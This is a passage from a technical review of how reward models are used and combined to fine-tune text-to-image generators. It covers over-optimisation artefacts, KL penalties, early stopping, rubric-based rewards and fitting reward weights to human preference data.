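| 7 billion parameters | HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
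| 7 billion parameters | Grounding DINO | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| 7 billion parameters | ORM | 0.442 | 0.580 | 0.598 |

All three rewards improved all three ratings for the small generator, which does not fit a simple account of reward hacking. The larger generator does show the pattern expected from reward hacking when trained on HPS, with better aesthetics but lower realism and consistency. One plausible reason for the difference is that the small generator made so many mistakes that even a crude reward could improve its images, while the larger one had less room to improve and could still exploit HPS's errors. ORM improved all three ratings at both sizes, though consistency rose only slightly in the larger generator.

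Hong and colleagues' own inspection was less favourable. They found misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head, and report such defects under every reward. GPT-4o may have missed many of these defects, or the original generator may have made them just as often. No independent raters compared the images before and after training, so the evidence that training made them worse comes only from automatic scores and the researchers' own inspection.

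### What over-optimised images look like

The style of the images depends on the reward. Janus-Pro trained on HPS produced images with vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours. Grounding DINO and ORM led to simpler scenes with an object in the centre, which makes sense because a detector finds a large, isolated object more easily than one in a cluttered scene.

Two research groups found that training on one reward can make a generator add people the prompt did not request. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built DiNa-LRM, a reward model that scores the generator's compressed internal representation of an image instead of the finished picture. They used it to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a fast form of GRPO. By step 780, the generator sometimes added unrequested people. It also drifted towards an anime or illustrated look when the prompt did not ask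 for realism.

*AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports the first of these problems in the same generator when it was trained on HPSv3. One prompt described only a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball. After 500 training steps, the generator added a person to the picture, and HPSv3 still gave it a high score.

DiNa-LRM and HPSv3 have different base networks, but both learned from the HPDv3 dataset. If the dataset's annotators tended to choose pictures of people, both reward models could have learned to favour them. Liu and colleagues report that their model tends to give such images higher scores. However, the two experiments also used the same generator, which may easily add people when training rewards it for doing so. Both papers illustrate the problem with selected examples, so its frequency is unknown.

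Rewards that measure one narrow skill can change images just as visibly. In *GDRO*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind *Pref-GRPO*, trained FLUX.1-dev to write legible text and, in separate runs, to satisfy GenEval's checks on objects, colours and positions. They compared their method, GDRO, with Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for generators of this type. With the text reward, Flow-GRPO made the lettering so large that it crowded out the rest of the picture, and a requested map became a giant banner. With the GenEval reward, many pictures became almost flat drawings.

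| Visual sign | Reward | Generator | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversaturated colours and vivid backgrounds | HPS | Janus-Pro | Hong and colleagues |
| Oversaturated colours | HPSv2 | FLUX.1-dev | *Pref-GRPO* |
| Unnatural darkness | UnifiedReward | FLUX.1-dev | *Pref-GRPO* |
| Plain scenes with centred objects | Grounding DINO or ORM | Janus-Pro | Hong and colleagues |
| Misshapen, duplicated or fused objects | HPS, Grounding DINO or ORM | Janus-Pro | Hong and colleagues |
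| Unrequested people | HPSv3 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Kao and colleagues |
| Unrequested people and an anime look | DiNa-LRM | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Liu and colleagues |
| Oversized text and lost detail | Text recognition | FLUX.1-dev | Wang and colleagues |
| Flat drawings with little background | GenEval checks | FLUX.1-dev | Wang and colleagues |

A developer can use these signs to guess which reward is causing trouble. For example, HPSv2 and UnifiedReward pushed the same generator towards different kinds of lighting. The effects in the table are not fixed, though, and another generator might respond differently to either reward.

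### More legible text in worse pictures

The text-writing experiment is especially useful because Wang and colleagues asked people about the results. The reward came from text-recognition software, which gives a full score when it reads the requested words correctly. In one example, it gave 1.0 to large, upright lettering but only 0.50 to slanted lettering that a person could read easily. A generator can therefore raise its score by enlarging and straightening words that were already correct.

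In the human study, 21 people each looked at 20 sets of four images. One image in each set came from the original FLUX.1-dev, one from GDRO and two from different stages of Flow-GRPO training. For each set, they chose a winner for text accuracy, match to the prompt and general quality. They could also declare a tie among the three trained versions.

| Version | Text-recognition score | Most accurate text | Best match to the prompt | Best quality |
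|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX.1-dev | 0.58 | 1.9% | 26.7% | 33.1% |
| GDRO | 0.87 | 5.5% | 33.1% | 33.8% |
| Flow-GRPO, 160 steps | 0.87 | 3.8% | 16.9% | 17.9% |
| Flow-GRPO, 400 steps | 0.95 | 6.2% | 9.5% | 8.1% |
| Tie among the trained versions | – | 82.6% | 13.8% | 7.1% |

The early improvement in text was real, since raters almost never chose the original generator for text accuracy. They usually called the three trained versions equal, and saw little or no benefit in the later rise in the text score from 0.87 to 0.95. During that later rise, Flow-GRPO's share of the quality votes fell by more than half, and the original generator ended up with four times as many quality votes as the final version.

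Raters could choose only one winner, so the two similar Flow-GRPO versions may have split votes. This matters for prompt match, where together they received 26.4% of the votes, almost the same as the original. The evidence of lower quality is stronger, because their combined 26.0% of the quality votes is still well below the original's 33.1% and GDRO's 33.8%. With only 20 sets of images, a few unusual prompts could also have influenced the shares.

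GDRO and the earlier Flow-GRPO version both reached 0.87 with the same reward, but GDRO received nearly twice as many votes for quality. The final score is therefore a poor measure of how much else training changed in the images.

Wang and colleagues also proposed an automatic "corrected score" that takes account of lost quality:

corrected score = r · (u − 3) + 0.2.

Here r is the text-recognition score and u is the average of three UnifiedReward ratings, for match to the prompt, coherence and style. The original generator scores 0.449, the earlier Flow-GRPO version 0.548, the later one 0.481 and GDRO 0.570. The score correctly drops over the last stage of Flow-GRPO training, but the later version still ranks above the original generator, although the raters clearly preferred the original's quality. In this formula, better text can make up for lost quality, but nobody asked people how much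 quality they would give up for better text.

Wang and colleagues report no human study for the GenEval results. Their evidence that quality fell consists of examples of flat, empty images and ratings from UnifiedReward. But UnifiedReward's rating for the match to the prompt rose as the images became plainer, because GenEval prompts list a few objects and don't specify detail. The researchers therefore left that rating out of the corrected score for GenEval.

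### Keeping the generator close to the original

The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the original generator. Training then maximises

average reward − β · KL(trained generator ‖ original generator).

KL measures how far the trained generator's distribution of images has moved from the original distribution, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution makes each image more or less likely according to its reward:

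P_trained(image) ∝ P_original(image) · e^(reward/β).

Suppose 1 in every 1,000 images from the original generator has a defect, and the reward model scores these images 1 point higher than the others, which all have the same score. With β = 0.5, the ideal solution raises the share of defective images from 0.1% to 0.7%. With β = 0.2, the share rises to 13%, and with β = 0.1, to 96%. The reward model's error is the same in each case, but it increases the share of defective images far more when the penalty is weaker. This helps explain how the same reward can produce mild improvements in one run and a dramatic failure in another.

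The right penalty strength, β, depends on the task. In the text experiment, GDRO worked well with β = 12 on its own scale. With β = 6, the text score approached 0.85 within about 100 steps, but the corrected score soon dropped. In the GenEval experiment, β = 6 worked better than 12, and β = 4 led to collapse. Wang and colleagues suggest that correcting the number and position of objects requires larger changes to an image than correcting its text, and that a strong penalty hinders those changes.

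Liu and colleagues report that several related methods delayed reward hacking. In ReFL, they kept training on ordinary images alongside the reward, and in reinforcement learning they used a KL penalty and limited the size of each update. Given the late-stage problems with unrequested people and anime styles, a delay may not be enough if training continues.

Human raters have not compared different penalty strengths in these experiments. They preferred GDRO's images to Flow-GRPO's at the same text score, but the two methods differ in more than the penalty. Flow-GRPO keeps generating new images during training, so it can produce and reinforce ever larger lettering. GDRO learns from a fixed set of 16 images per prompt, made before training, and adds a term that keeps the highest-scoring image in each group from becoming less likely. Any of these differences could have protected image quality.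 Learning from a fixed set also halved the computing time in the text experiment, from 59.7 to 29.6 GPU-hours.

### Stopping early

Stopping sooner also limits how far the generator can move. In the human study, this reduced the damage but apparently did not prevent it. When judging quality, raters chose the Flow-GRPO version from step 160 about twice as often as the one from step 400, but still much less often than the original.

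It is hard to know when to stop, so developers often monitor a second scorer that is not used in training. Liu and colleagues monitored PickScore, which rose with DiNa-LRM's score early in training and later levelled off or fell. They interpret this as a sign of over-optimisation. Wang and colleagues found a similar turning point. In the GenEval run, their corrected score began to fall after about 100 GPU-hours of Flow-GRPO training, while the GenEval score kept rising.

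A fall in the second score is a useful warning, but a continued rise does not guarantee better images, because the second scorer may share the training reward's errors. PickScore and ImageReward did so with the oversaturated images in *Pref-GRPO*. Liu and colleagues' evidence of declining quality is also limited to PickScore results and selected images, with no human ratings. A small human comparison of a few saved versions, like the one for GDRO, would show more reliably when to stop training.

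### Removing what the score gives to every prompt

Another approach changes the reward so that general attractiveness counts for less. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) did this in *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models*, with a method called TextNorm. The reward model scores an image against its real prompt and against several altered prompts with different meanings. TextNorm then converts the scores into a share for the real prompt:

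confidence = e^(s₀/t) / (e^(s₀/t) + e^(s₁/t) + … + e^(sₙ/t)).

Here s₀ is the score with the real prompt, the other s values are the scores with altered prompts, and t is a temperature. Suppose t is 1 and there is one altered prompt. A glossy image that scores 28 with either prompt gets a confidence of 0.50. A plainer image that scores 26 with the real prompt and 24 with the altered one gets 0.88. The plainer image gets a higher confidence despite its lower original score because its score drops when the prompt is altered.

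Under TextNorm, anything that raises the score equally for every prompt cancels out, and saturated colours may often do so. Kim and colleagues report that, in human comparisons of how well images matched the prompt, training with TextNorm won twice as often as training with the unmodified rewards. This is good evidence that TextNorm improves the match to the prompt, as it was designed to do. It is weaker evidence that people found the images more attractive or noticed fewer defects, since a duplicated limb also leaves the difference in score between two prompts largely unchanged. The reward would then neither encourage nor discourage the defect.

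SRPO, from *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025), uses a similar idea for style. The reward model scores the same image twice, once with words for a desired quality added to the prompt and once with words for an undesired one:

reward = score with desired words − score with undesired words.

For example, the first prompt might ask for a realistic photograph and the second for a computer-generated look. If oversaturation adds 0.02 to both scores, subtracting one from the other removes this bias. If it adds 0.02 with the first prompt and 0.01 with the second, half of the original bias remains.

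Shen and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev and report that human ratings of its realism and aesthetic quality improved more than threefold. They also changed how the reward's gradient reaches the early denoising steps, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to using the difference between scores. The method needs a reward model that responds properly to the words added to the prompt. This is a demanding requirement, since HPSv2.1 gave a higher score to the image that better fit the prompt in only 56.5% of Guo and colleagues' tests with deliberately unattractive styles.

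### Scoring against written rules

AutoRubric-T2I replaces the single learned score with a set of written rules. For example, one rule covers realistic lighting and colour, and another covers random artefacts and melting features. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, checks an image against each rule and gives a probability that the answer is "yes". The reward is a weighted sum of these probabilities.

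Kao and colleagues derived the rules from only 256 preference pairs. Gemini 3 Flash wrote explanations of why people had chosen one image over the other and turned them into general rules. A regression then found weights that predicted the choices and discarded rules that added little. Over ten rounds, the procedure identified pairs that the current rules ranked wrongly, added new rules to cover them and refitted the weights. It kept at most 20 rules with positive weights after each round.

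They then trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the rules and, in separate runs, on ordinary reward scores. The effect of training on HPSv3 depended on the benchmark. On short prompts from UniGenBench++, an automatic benchmark for following instructions, the original generator scored 61.0%. Training on HPSv3 lowered this to 58.8%, while training on rules derived from HPSv3's data raised it to 62.7%. On short prompts from TIIF, another automatic benchmark, the original generator scored 65.3%, and both methods raised the score, to 68.8% with HPSv3 and 71.6% with the rules.

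In the human study, 30 graduate students chose the best of four images for each of 20 prompts. The images came from the original generator, a version trained on an ordinary reward score, a version trained with an earlier rule-based method, and AutoRubric-T2I. The students chose AutoRubric-T2I's image 44.8% of the time, well above the 25% expected by chance. Kao and colleagues give a confidence interval of 40.7% to 48.9%. This is probably too narrow if it treats all 600 votes as independent, because they concern only 20 prompts.

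This is direct evidence that people liked the new method's images best in this set. But Kao and colleagues report only the winning share, so we can't tell whether people preferred the original generator or the version trained on an ordinary reward. Their evidence that ordinary reward training made images worse consists of benchmark scores and selected examples.

Written rules also make a reward much easier to inspect and change than HPSv3's single score. In the set derived from HPSv3's data, the rule with the largest weight, 1.52, favours realistic and sophisticated lighting, colour and atmosphere. Another, with a weight of 0.76, puts composition and atmosphere ahead of accurate text or object counts when the picture looks much better overall. A rule that an image must include all the main subjects in the prompt has a weight of only 0.10. However, each image needs a separate check for every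 rule, which takes about 20 times as much computation as an ordinary reward based on a vision-language model.

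## Fitting reward weights to human choices

AutoRubric-T2I's rules get their weights from a regression on human choices. The same method can combine any set of reward models into one score,

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K,

where r₁ to r_K are the scores that K reward models give an image, and w₁ to w_K are the reward weights. The aim is to find weights for which people usually prefer the image with the higher R.

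### What a plain sum does

When every weight is set to 1, the reward model with the widest scale determines the result. Mannering and colleagues scored two generated faces with four reward models. Stable Diffusion 1.5 made one from a prompt for an attractive face. GPT-Image-2 made the other from a blurred copy of the first and a prompt for an unattractive face.

| Reward model | Attractive face | Unattractive face | Gap | Share of total gap |
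|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 11% |
| PickScore | 20.52 | 20.03 | 0.49 | 20% |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 1.6% |
| MPS | 9.23 | 7.55 | 1.68 | 67% |

With equal weights, the attractive face leads by 2.49 points, and MPS accounts for about two thirds of that lead. PickScore gives by far the largest scores but accounts for only a fifth of the lead, because only the difference between the two images' scores counts. HPSv2.1 adds almost nothing, but its small gap may represent a more confident prediction than PickScore's larger one, because the two models use different units. Reporting HPSv2.1's scores on the 100-point scale would raise its gap to 4 and its share of the lead to 62%.

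Over many images, what matters is how much each reward's scores vary among images for the same prompt. The effective weight of reward k is

effective weight = w_k · s_k,

where s_k is the standard deviation of those scores. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, show why this product matters in GRPO training. If the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between one reward and the total equals its effective weight divided by the total's standard deviation. Suppose two rewards have weights of 1 and standard deviations of 1 and 5. The total has a standard deviation of √(1 + 25), or 5.1, so the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Training on this sum mostly ignores the first reward.

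Ichihara and colleagues trained language models to translate English into Japanese, using the sum of an accuracy score and a readability score as the reward. The readability score varied more than the accuracy score. One model raised its readability score by avoiding difficult Japanese words, and eventually stopped writing in Japanese.

Correlated rewards also reinforce each other. Suppose three rewards each have an effective weight of 1, and two of them are similar preference models whose scores have a correlation of 0.9. Each of the two then has a correlation of 0.87 with the total, while the third, unrelated reward has only 0.46. Adding a second preference model to a sum therefore reduces the influence of a prompt-matching reward, even if its weight stays the same.

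### Putting scores on a common scale

Developers can standardise scores within each prompt or over a whole dataset, or replace them with ranks. In the earlier GRPO example, one group of images scored from 0.300 to 0.302 and another from 0.2 to 0.4. The table gives the best image's lead over the worst in each group.

| Scale | Lead in the close group | Lead in the wide group |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.002 | 0.2 |
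| Standardised within each prompt | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Standardised over both prompts together | 0.04 | 4.00 |
| Rank, from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 |

GRPO calculates advantages by standardising rewards within each prompt. Ichihara and colleagues standardise each reward this way before adding the rewards together, as does GDPO, a training method that *DVAO* (2026) describes. Every reward then has a standard deviation of 1 for every prompt, so its reward weight and effective weight are equal. The drawback is that standardising enlarges trivial gaps between scores, as it does in GRPO.

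Standardising rewards within a group also makes the penalty for a defect depend on the other images. Suppose a reward gives 1 to clean images and 0 to defective ones. In a group of eight, a single defective image ends up 3.0 points behind the clean ones after standardising, but if four are defective, each ends up only 2.0 points behind. *Plan-R1* (2025), which is about trajectory planning, warns that dividing by the standard deviation can distort the priorities that the reward scales were meant to express.

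Standardising over a dataset uses one standard deviation per reward for all prompts, so small gaps stay small. The developer should first subtract each prompt's average score to keep arbitrary differences between prompts out of the calculation. If a reward's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 within prompts and its prompt averages have a standard deviation of 1.2, the overall standard deviation is 1.3. Dividing by 1.3 reduces the useful variation within prompts to 0.38 instead of 1, so the reward loses more than half of its intended influence.

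Ranking replaces each image's score with the share of the other images it beats. Wang and colleagues use such a scale in *Pref-GRPO*. This limits the effect of a single wildly wrong score, but a narrow win counts as much as a clear one. Lee and colleagues' estimated win rates work similarly but preserve some of the difference between narrow and clear wins.

Standardising over a dataset is usually the most sensible of these options for predicting human choices. People probably choose almost at random between images in the close group and much more consistently between images in the wide group. One set of weights can describe both groups only if the scale preserves this difference.

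### From choices to weights

For each pair that people have judged, take the difference between the two images' scores on every reward:

d_k = r_k(A) − r_k(B).

The Bradley-Terry model, applied to the combined score, then gives

P(A over B) = σ(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w_K d_K).

This is a logistic regression with the score differences as inputs and the human choice as the outcome. If y is 1 when the person chose A and 0 when they chose B, the best weights minimise

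−Σ [y · log P + (1 − y) · log(1 − P)],

summed over all pairs. For a tie, y is 0.5. The regression should have no constant term, because a constant would favour whichever image happened to be listed first.

A reward's fitted weight depends on the units of its scores. If a developer divides all of a reward's scores by 10, its weight becomes ten times as large and the predictions stay the same. Standardising each reward over the whole dataset therefore makes the weights easier to compare without changing the predictions of an ordinary fit. Standardising within each prompt does change the predictions, because it divides the scores by a different number for each prompt.

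The formula assumes that each image has its own quality and that people compare the two. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* points out that this ignores interactions between the images. *DyCoRM* (2026), a reward model that scores images by a stated criterion, gave consistently better results in a version that compared both images directly than in one that scored them separately, which suggests that the assumption may reduce accuracy somewhat.

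The small example below uses two standardised rewards, one for looks and one for match to the prompt. Each row gives the chosen image's score minus the rejected image's, so a negative number means the rejected image scored higher on that reward.

| Pair | Lead in looks | Lead in prompt match | Fitted probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 90% |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 57% |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 82% |
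| 4 | 2 | −1 | 66% |
| 5 | 1 | −1 | 43% |
| 6 | −1 | 0 | 28% |

The calculation starts with both weights at zero, which makes every probability 50%. The leads in looks add up to 1 and the leads in prompt match add up to 2, so the first adjustment raises the weight for prompt match twice as much. Later adjustments depend most on the choices that the current weights predict badly. The weights settle at 0.95 for looks and 1.22 for prompt match.

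The combined score favours the chosen image in four of the six pairs. Each reward alone does so in three, and prompt match ties in one more. No weights could get both pair 2 and pair 5 right, because the same trade-off led to opposite choices. Six pairs are also far too few to estimate the weights precisely. The standard errors are 1.1 and 1.2, about as large as the weights. With 600 pairs in the same proportions, the errors would fall to 0.11 and 0.12.

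Some human data consist of ratings instead of choices. In *MetaMetrics*, Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2024) rescale each metric to run from 0 to 1 and search for the weights whose combined score agrees best with human ratings. Their Bayesian search tries a set of weights, estimates which others are promising and tries those next. They tested the method on text and image captions, and measured agreement in several of these tasks by rank correlation.

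### VisionReward's learned weights

VisionReward applies logistic regression to 61 yes-or-no questions: 25 about fidelity, 14 about quality, 13 about composition, eight about safety and emotion, and one about the prompt. Each "yes" counts as 1 and each "no" as 0, except on the prompt question, where Xu and colleagues use a probability from VQAScore.

The weights were fitted to 44,000 human-judged pairs, 24,000 from HPDv2 and 20,000 from ImageReward's dataset. The procedure set negative weights to zero after each pass through the data and continued until the weights settled. Of the 60 questions in the published list, 28 received positive weights and 27 ended at zero. The other five only establish whether something is present, such as a human hand, and have no weight.

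| Subject | Questions with positive weights | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Shows what the prompt describes 2.354 | 2.354 |
| Composition | Not empty 0.583; not monotonous 0.211; prominent subject 0.131; avoids asymmetry 0.102; avoids an unclear subject 0.070; symmetrical 0.069; very rich 0.056; rich 0.044 | 1.266 |
| Clarity and colour | Not dark 0.077; bright 0.076; clear 0.068; not blurry 0.065; very clear 0.051; colours not ugly 0.042; not completely blurry 0.032 | 0.411 |
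| Bodies, faces and hands | Body completely correct 0.082; no serious errors in the face 0.077; hands perfect 0.072; no obvious errors in the body 0.055; no errors in the face 0.031; no serious errors in the body 0.030 | 0.347 |
| Detail | Not fragmented 0.115; not hard to recognise 0.017; very exquisite 0.010 | 0.142 |
| Emotion and safety | Very positive emotion 0.051; no serious harm 0.015; no obvious harm 0.012 | 0.078 |

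The prompt question's weight is larger than all the others combined, but its influence also depends on how much VQAScore varies among images for one prompt. Variation also matters for the second-largest weight, 0.583, which rewards an image for not being empty. If only 1 image in 100 is empty, the answers have a standard deviation of 0.10, so the effective weight (the weight times the standard deviation) is 0.06. The question about monotony has a much smaller weight, but if half the images pass, its effective weight is 0.11.

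Some of the trade-offs look strange. The question about bright colours has a weight of 0.076 and the one about perfect hands 0.072, while the other three questions about hand quality have no weight. If all the other answers are the same, an image with bright colours and badly malformed hands therefore scores slightly higher than one with ordinary colours and perfect hands.

A weight measures how well VisionReward's answers predict human choices, so a small weight on hands does not show that people care little about them. VisionReward was right only 26% of the time about whether hands were essentially correct, and 38% about whether they avoided obvious errors. A reliable hand detector might get a much larger weight from the same human choices.

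A question can also get a weight of zero because it overlaps with others. The question of whether an image avoids very coarse detail correlates with human preference at 0.25, one of the higher values in the list, yet its weight is zero. Questions about blur and fragmentation probably provide much of the same information. Xu and colleagues report that accuracy rises considerably as they add questions, but stays high when they fit all of them and then remove those with the smallest weights. It seems useful to start with many questions, even if the final score needs only some of them.

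### Why WorldJen rules out negative weights

*WORLDJEN* (Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits, 2026) fits weights for judging video generators. Gemini 3 Flash answered ten questions on each of 16 qualities, such as smooth motion and match to the prompt, on a scale from 1 to 5. Seven people also voted between videos from six generators on 50 prompts. The paper fits the weights to 1,653 of these votes, covering 30 prompts, and keeps the other 20 prompts for testing.

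They used ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights:

minimise Σ c · (−log P of the actual choice) + λ · Σ w_k², with every w_k ≥ 0.

c is 3 if the voter found the chosen video much better, 2 if clearly better and 1 if slightly better. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and they chose it by repeatedly fitting on four fifths of the 1,653 votes and testing on the rest.

Matching the prompt received the largest weight, 0.264 out of a total of 1. Composition and framing received 0.130, and staying on the subject throughout the video received 0.126. Five qualities ended with a weight of zero, including the realism of human figures and the permanence of objects.

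Without the constraint, these five would have had negative weights. A negative weight on human realism would give a video a higher score if its people looked worse and all its other scores were equal. Such weights are more likely to come from overlap between the scores or errors in Gemini's judgements than from what viewers want. They might do little harm in prediction, but training a generator on such a score would reward it for making people less realistic. The constraint prevents this, although a zero weight still doesn't reward the generator for drawing people well. Inbasekar and colleagues stress that these five qualities may still matter to viewers.

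Another type of penalty set the same five weights to zero, so the choice of penalty is unlikely to explain the zeros. However, both fits used the same votes, and new votes could still produce different zeros.

Weighting votes by confidence is meant to measure strength of feeling, which ordinary votes leave out. However, voters used the confidence labels very differently. One voter, a co-author, called the chosen video "much better" in 56.5% of comparisons, and another in 5.2%. The co-author's votes had an average weight of 2.4, compared with 1.7 for the other voter's. Part of this difference may come from how they used the labels rather than how strongly they felt.

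On the 1,043 votes for the held-out prompts, the fitted score predicted 62.6% of choices correctly. Two voters agreed 66.9% of the time, so the best possible accuracy was between 67% and 79%. The fitted score ranked the six generators in the same order as the human votes, but so did a plain average of the 16 qualities, so the ranking gives no evidence that fitting the weights helped.

### Weights for individual users

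People with different tastes need different weights. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, fit separate weights for each user from that user's past choices. They first tested the method on five synthetic users with known weights for CLIP, the LAION predictor, colourfulness, HPS and PickScore. Each synthetic user always chose the image with the higher weighted score. After fitting on 100 pairs, the method correctly predicted 89% to 91% of choices on another 100 pairs, compared with 77% to 82% for the best single reward.

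For real people, they used the 631 Pick-a-Pic users with the most recorded choices and replaced the five rewards with 50 scores for visual traits. A vision-language model labelled 50,000 images for 512 attributes, such as art style and mood, and a second network compressed the labels into the 50 scores. A small scoring network then learned to predict these scores and people's preferences from an image and its prompt.

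Some users had only 11 to 20 pairs for fitting, far too few to determine 50 weights. Bai and colleagues therefore write each user's weights as

w_user = G + b_user,

where G is shared by everyone and b_user is a personal adjustment. A penalty keeps b_user small unless the user's choices clearly support a larger one. Users with short histories therefore stay close to the shared weights.

| Method | Accuracy on 50 unseen pairs per user |
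|---|---|
| Shared weights, fixed scoring network | 65.9% |
| Personal weights, fixed scoring network | 74.0% |
| Shared weights, scoring network updated with users' choices | 69.5% |
| Full method | 77.1% |

Personal weights improve accuracy by about eight points, whether or not the scoring network is also updated. Real users are still harder to predict than synthetic ones, because their choices are inconsistent and the 50 traits may leave out things they care about.

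The real-user figures may be somewhat too high. Consecutive Pick-a-Pic pairs often share an image, because the app replaces only the rejected one. Bai and colleagues describe holding out individual pairs, not whole prompts. If the same image appears in both the fitting and held-out sets, the figures may partly reflect that image's earlier win. This would affect all four rows, though it could raise the figure for personal weights more.

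Bai and colleagues also used the personal scores to adjust the starting noise of Stable Diffusion 3.5. GPT-5.5 wrote a profile of each user's taste from ten past choices, then chose the resulting images over ordinary ones 63.0% of the time. The users did not judge the images, so this shows only that the images matched GPT-5.5's description of their taste.

Many datasets do not record who made each choice. For such data, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose training several reward models and using weights to set each one's share of a vote. They test this on language models. If 60% of people prefer response A, reward models with 60% of the vote should score it higher. A weighted sum of scores would produce a single ranking and hide the preference of the other 40%.

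### Good predictions from wrong weights

Bai and colleagues' synthetic users also show that fitted weights can misstate how much a user values each reward. One user's true weight for PickScore was 0.22, but the fitted weight averaged 0.44. The LAION predictor's fitted weight was 0 instead of 0.11. PickScore overlaps with several of the other rewards, so the fit can shift weight from them to PickScore and still predict ordinary choices.

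With two rewards, correlation between their score differences increases the variance of each fitted weight by a factor of about 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, the factor is 5.3, so a developer needs about five times as many pairs to estimate the weights as precisely as with uncorrelated rewards. The fit may still estimate the sum of the two weights fairly precisely when the split between them is almost arbitrary.

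How the weight is divided between PickScore and HPS matters little when the score only ranks ordinary images, because the two rewards rise and fall together. During training, however, a generator may learn to raise PickScore without raising HPS. A score weighted mainly toward PickScore will then rise far more than one weighted mainly toward HPS, even though both predicted the original human choices equally well.

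The regression also fits the raters' biases. If raters prefer images with attractive faces, for example, rewards that favour such faces will tend to get more weight, and checking against held-out votes from similar raters will not reveal the problem.

### Defects that should rule an image out

A weighted sum lets a high score on one quality make up for a low score on another, but some requirements cannot be traded off this way. In the *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, annotators compare images first on how well they match the prompt, then on structural distortion, then on texture, and last on aesthetic appeal. Because this order is strict, aesthetic appeal cannot make up for a distorted body.

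Very unequal weights can imitate a strict order of priority if the scores have fixed limits. Suppose each of the four qualities is scored from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. Half a point on one quality must outweigh four points on every lower-priority quality combined. If the weight for aesthetics is 1, the weight for texture must exceed 8, distortion 72, and prompt match 648. Texture and aesthetics would affect the ranking only when the more important scores were equal, and a small error in the prompt-match score would override everything else.

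A regression on ordinary votes is unlikely to find such weights, especially if few of the pairs contain serious defects. Scores can also be multiplied, so that a zero on any one of them makes the product zero. Winata and colleagues tried adding products of pairs of metrics, but a plain weighted sum agreed better with human ratings. Their tasks did not test for image defects, so a separate rule may still be better for defects. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* keeps unwanted additions and known forms of reward hacking out of its preference score and penalises them separately.

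### When training changes the images

Training can change the effective weights even if the reward weights stay fixed. Suppose a prompt-matching reward has a weight of 2 and its scores vary by 0.10 among images for the same prompt, so its effective weight is 0.20. Suppose a preference reward also has an effective weight of 0.20. As the generator improves, nearly every image matches the prompt, and the variation in prompt-matching scores falls to 0.02, which reduces that reward's effective weight to 0.04. If the preference reward's effective weight is still 0.20, it now has five times as much influence.

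Standardising within each prompt would prevent this shift, but it would also magnify the remaining differences in prompt match, which may be mostly noise.

The relationship between scores and human choices can also change. If people slightly prefer stronger colours in the original images, a reward that rises with saturation gets a positive weight, and the weighted sum keeps favouring more saturation even after training oversaturates the images. VisionReward's weights carry this risk because they came from collections of images that existed in 2023.

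### How many pairs and which checks

For a few weakly correlated rewards, about 1,000 pairs should give usable weights. If the scores are standardised and most choices are fairly close, the standard error of each weight is roughly √(2/n), where n is the number of pairs. With 1,000 pairs this is 0.045, so the margin of error is about 0.09. If two rewards have a correlation of 0.9, the margin grows to about 0.20, and more than 5,000 pairs are needed to bring it back to 0.09.

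As more pairs are added, accuracy stops improving before the weights stop changing. Xu and colleagues refitted VisionReward with different numbers of pairs and tested it on HPDv2. Accuracy was 77.6% with 200 pairs, 80.3% with 500, 80.6% with 1,000 and 81.3% with 4,000, with no further gain at 8,000. A developer who wants to interpret the weights, or train a generator on them, should therefore also refit them on random samples of the prompts and see how much they change.

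The pairs should cover many prompts. WorldJen's 1,653 votes concern only 450 pairs of videos from 30 prompts, so they contain less information than votes on 1,653 separate pairs would. All pairs from one prompt should go into either the fitting data or the test data, as they did in WorldJen, so that no image appears in both. Leaving some annotators' votes out of the fitting data makes it possible to test whether the weights suit other people, and leaving out all of one generator's images makes it possible to test whether the weights work on unfamiliar images.

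The fitted score should also beat both the best single reward and a simple average of the standardised rewards. About 1,000 test pairs are enough to detect a moderate improvement. If two sets of weights disagree on 100 of these pairs and one is right on 60 of the 100, its accuracy is two percentage points higher, with a standard error of one point. Detecting a smaller lead would take more pairs.

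If the score will be used to train an image generator, people should also compare images from the trained generator. When the score no longer predicts their choices, the developer can add those comparisons to the data and refit the weights before training continues.

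## Training on several rewards and asking people to judge

Weights fitted to votes can predict which of two existing images people prefer, but they may not do so for new images made by a generator trained on the weighted sum. The direct test is to train copies of one generator on the mixture and on each reward alone, then ask people to compare the results. Few experiments do all of this. Most use reward models or a vision-language model as the judge, and those that ask people often leave out the most informative comparison.

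Ba and colleagues describe two methods from 2024 that handle the weights differently. ReNO adds several rewards with chosen weights, then adjusts the starting noise. Parrot chooses its training examples without weights, by picking images that beat others on every reward at once. It also trains a network that expands the user's prompt.

### Mixtures judged by people

In *T2I-R1*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro with GRPO on several combinations of rewards, taking an unweighted average when they used more than one. The rewards were HPS, the object detector Grounding DINO, the prompt-matching model ORM, and GIT, an older question-answering model that checks each object and its attributes.

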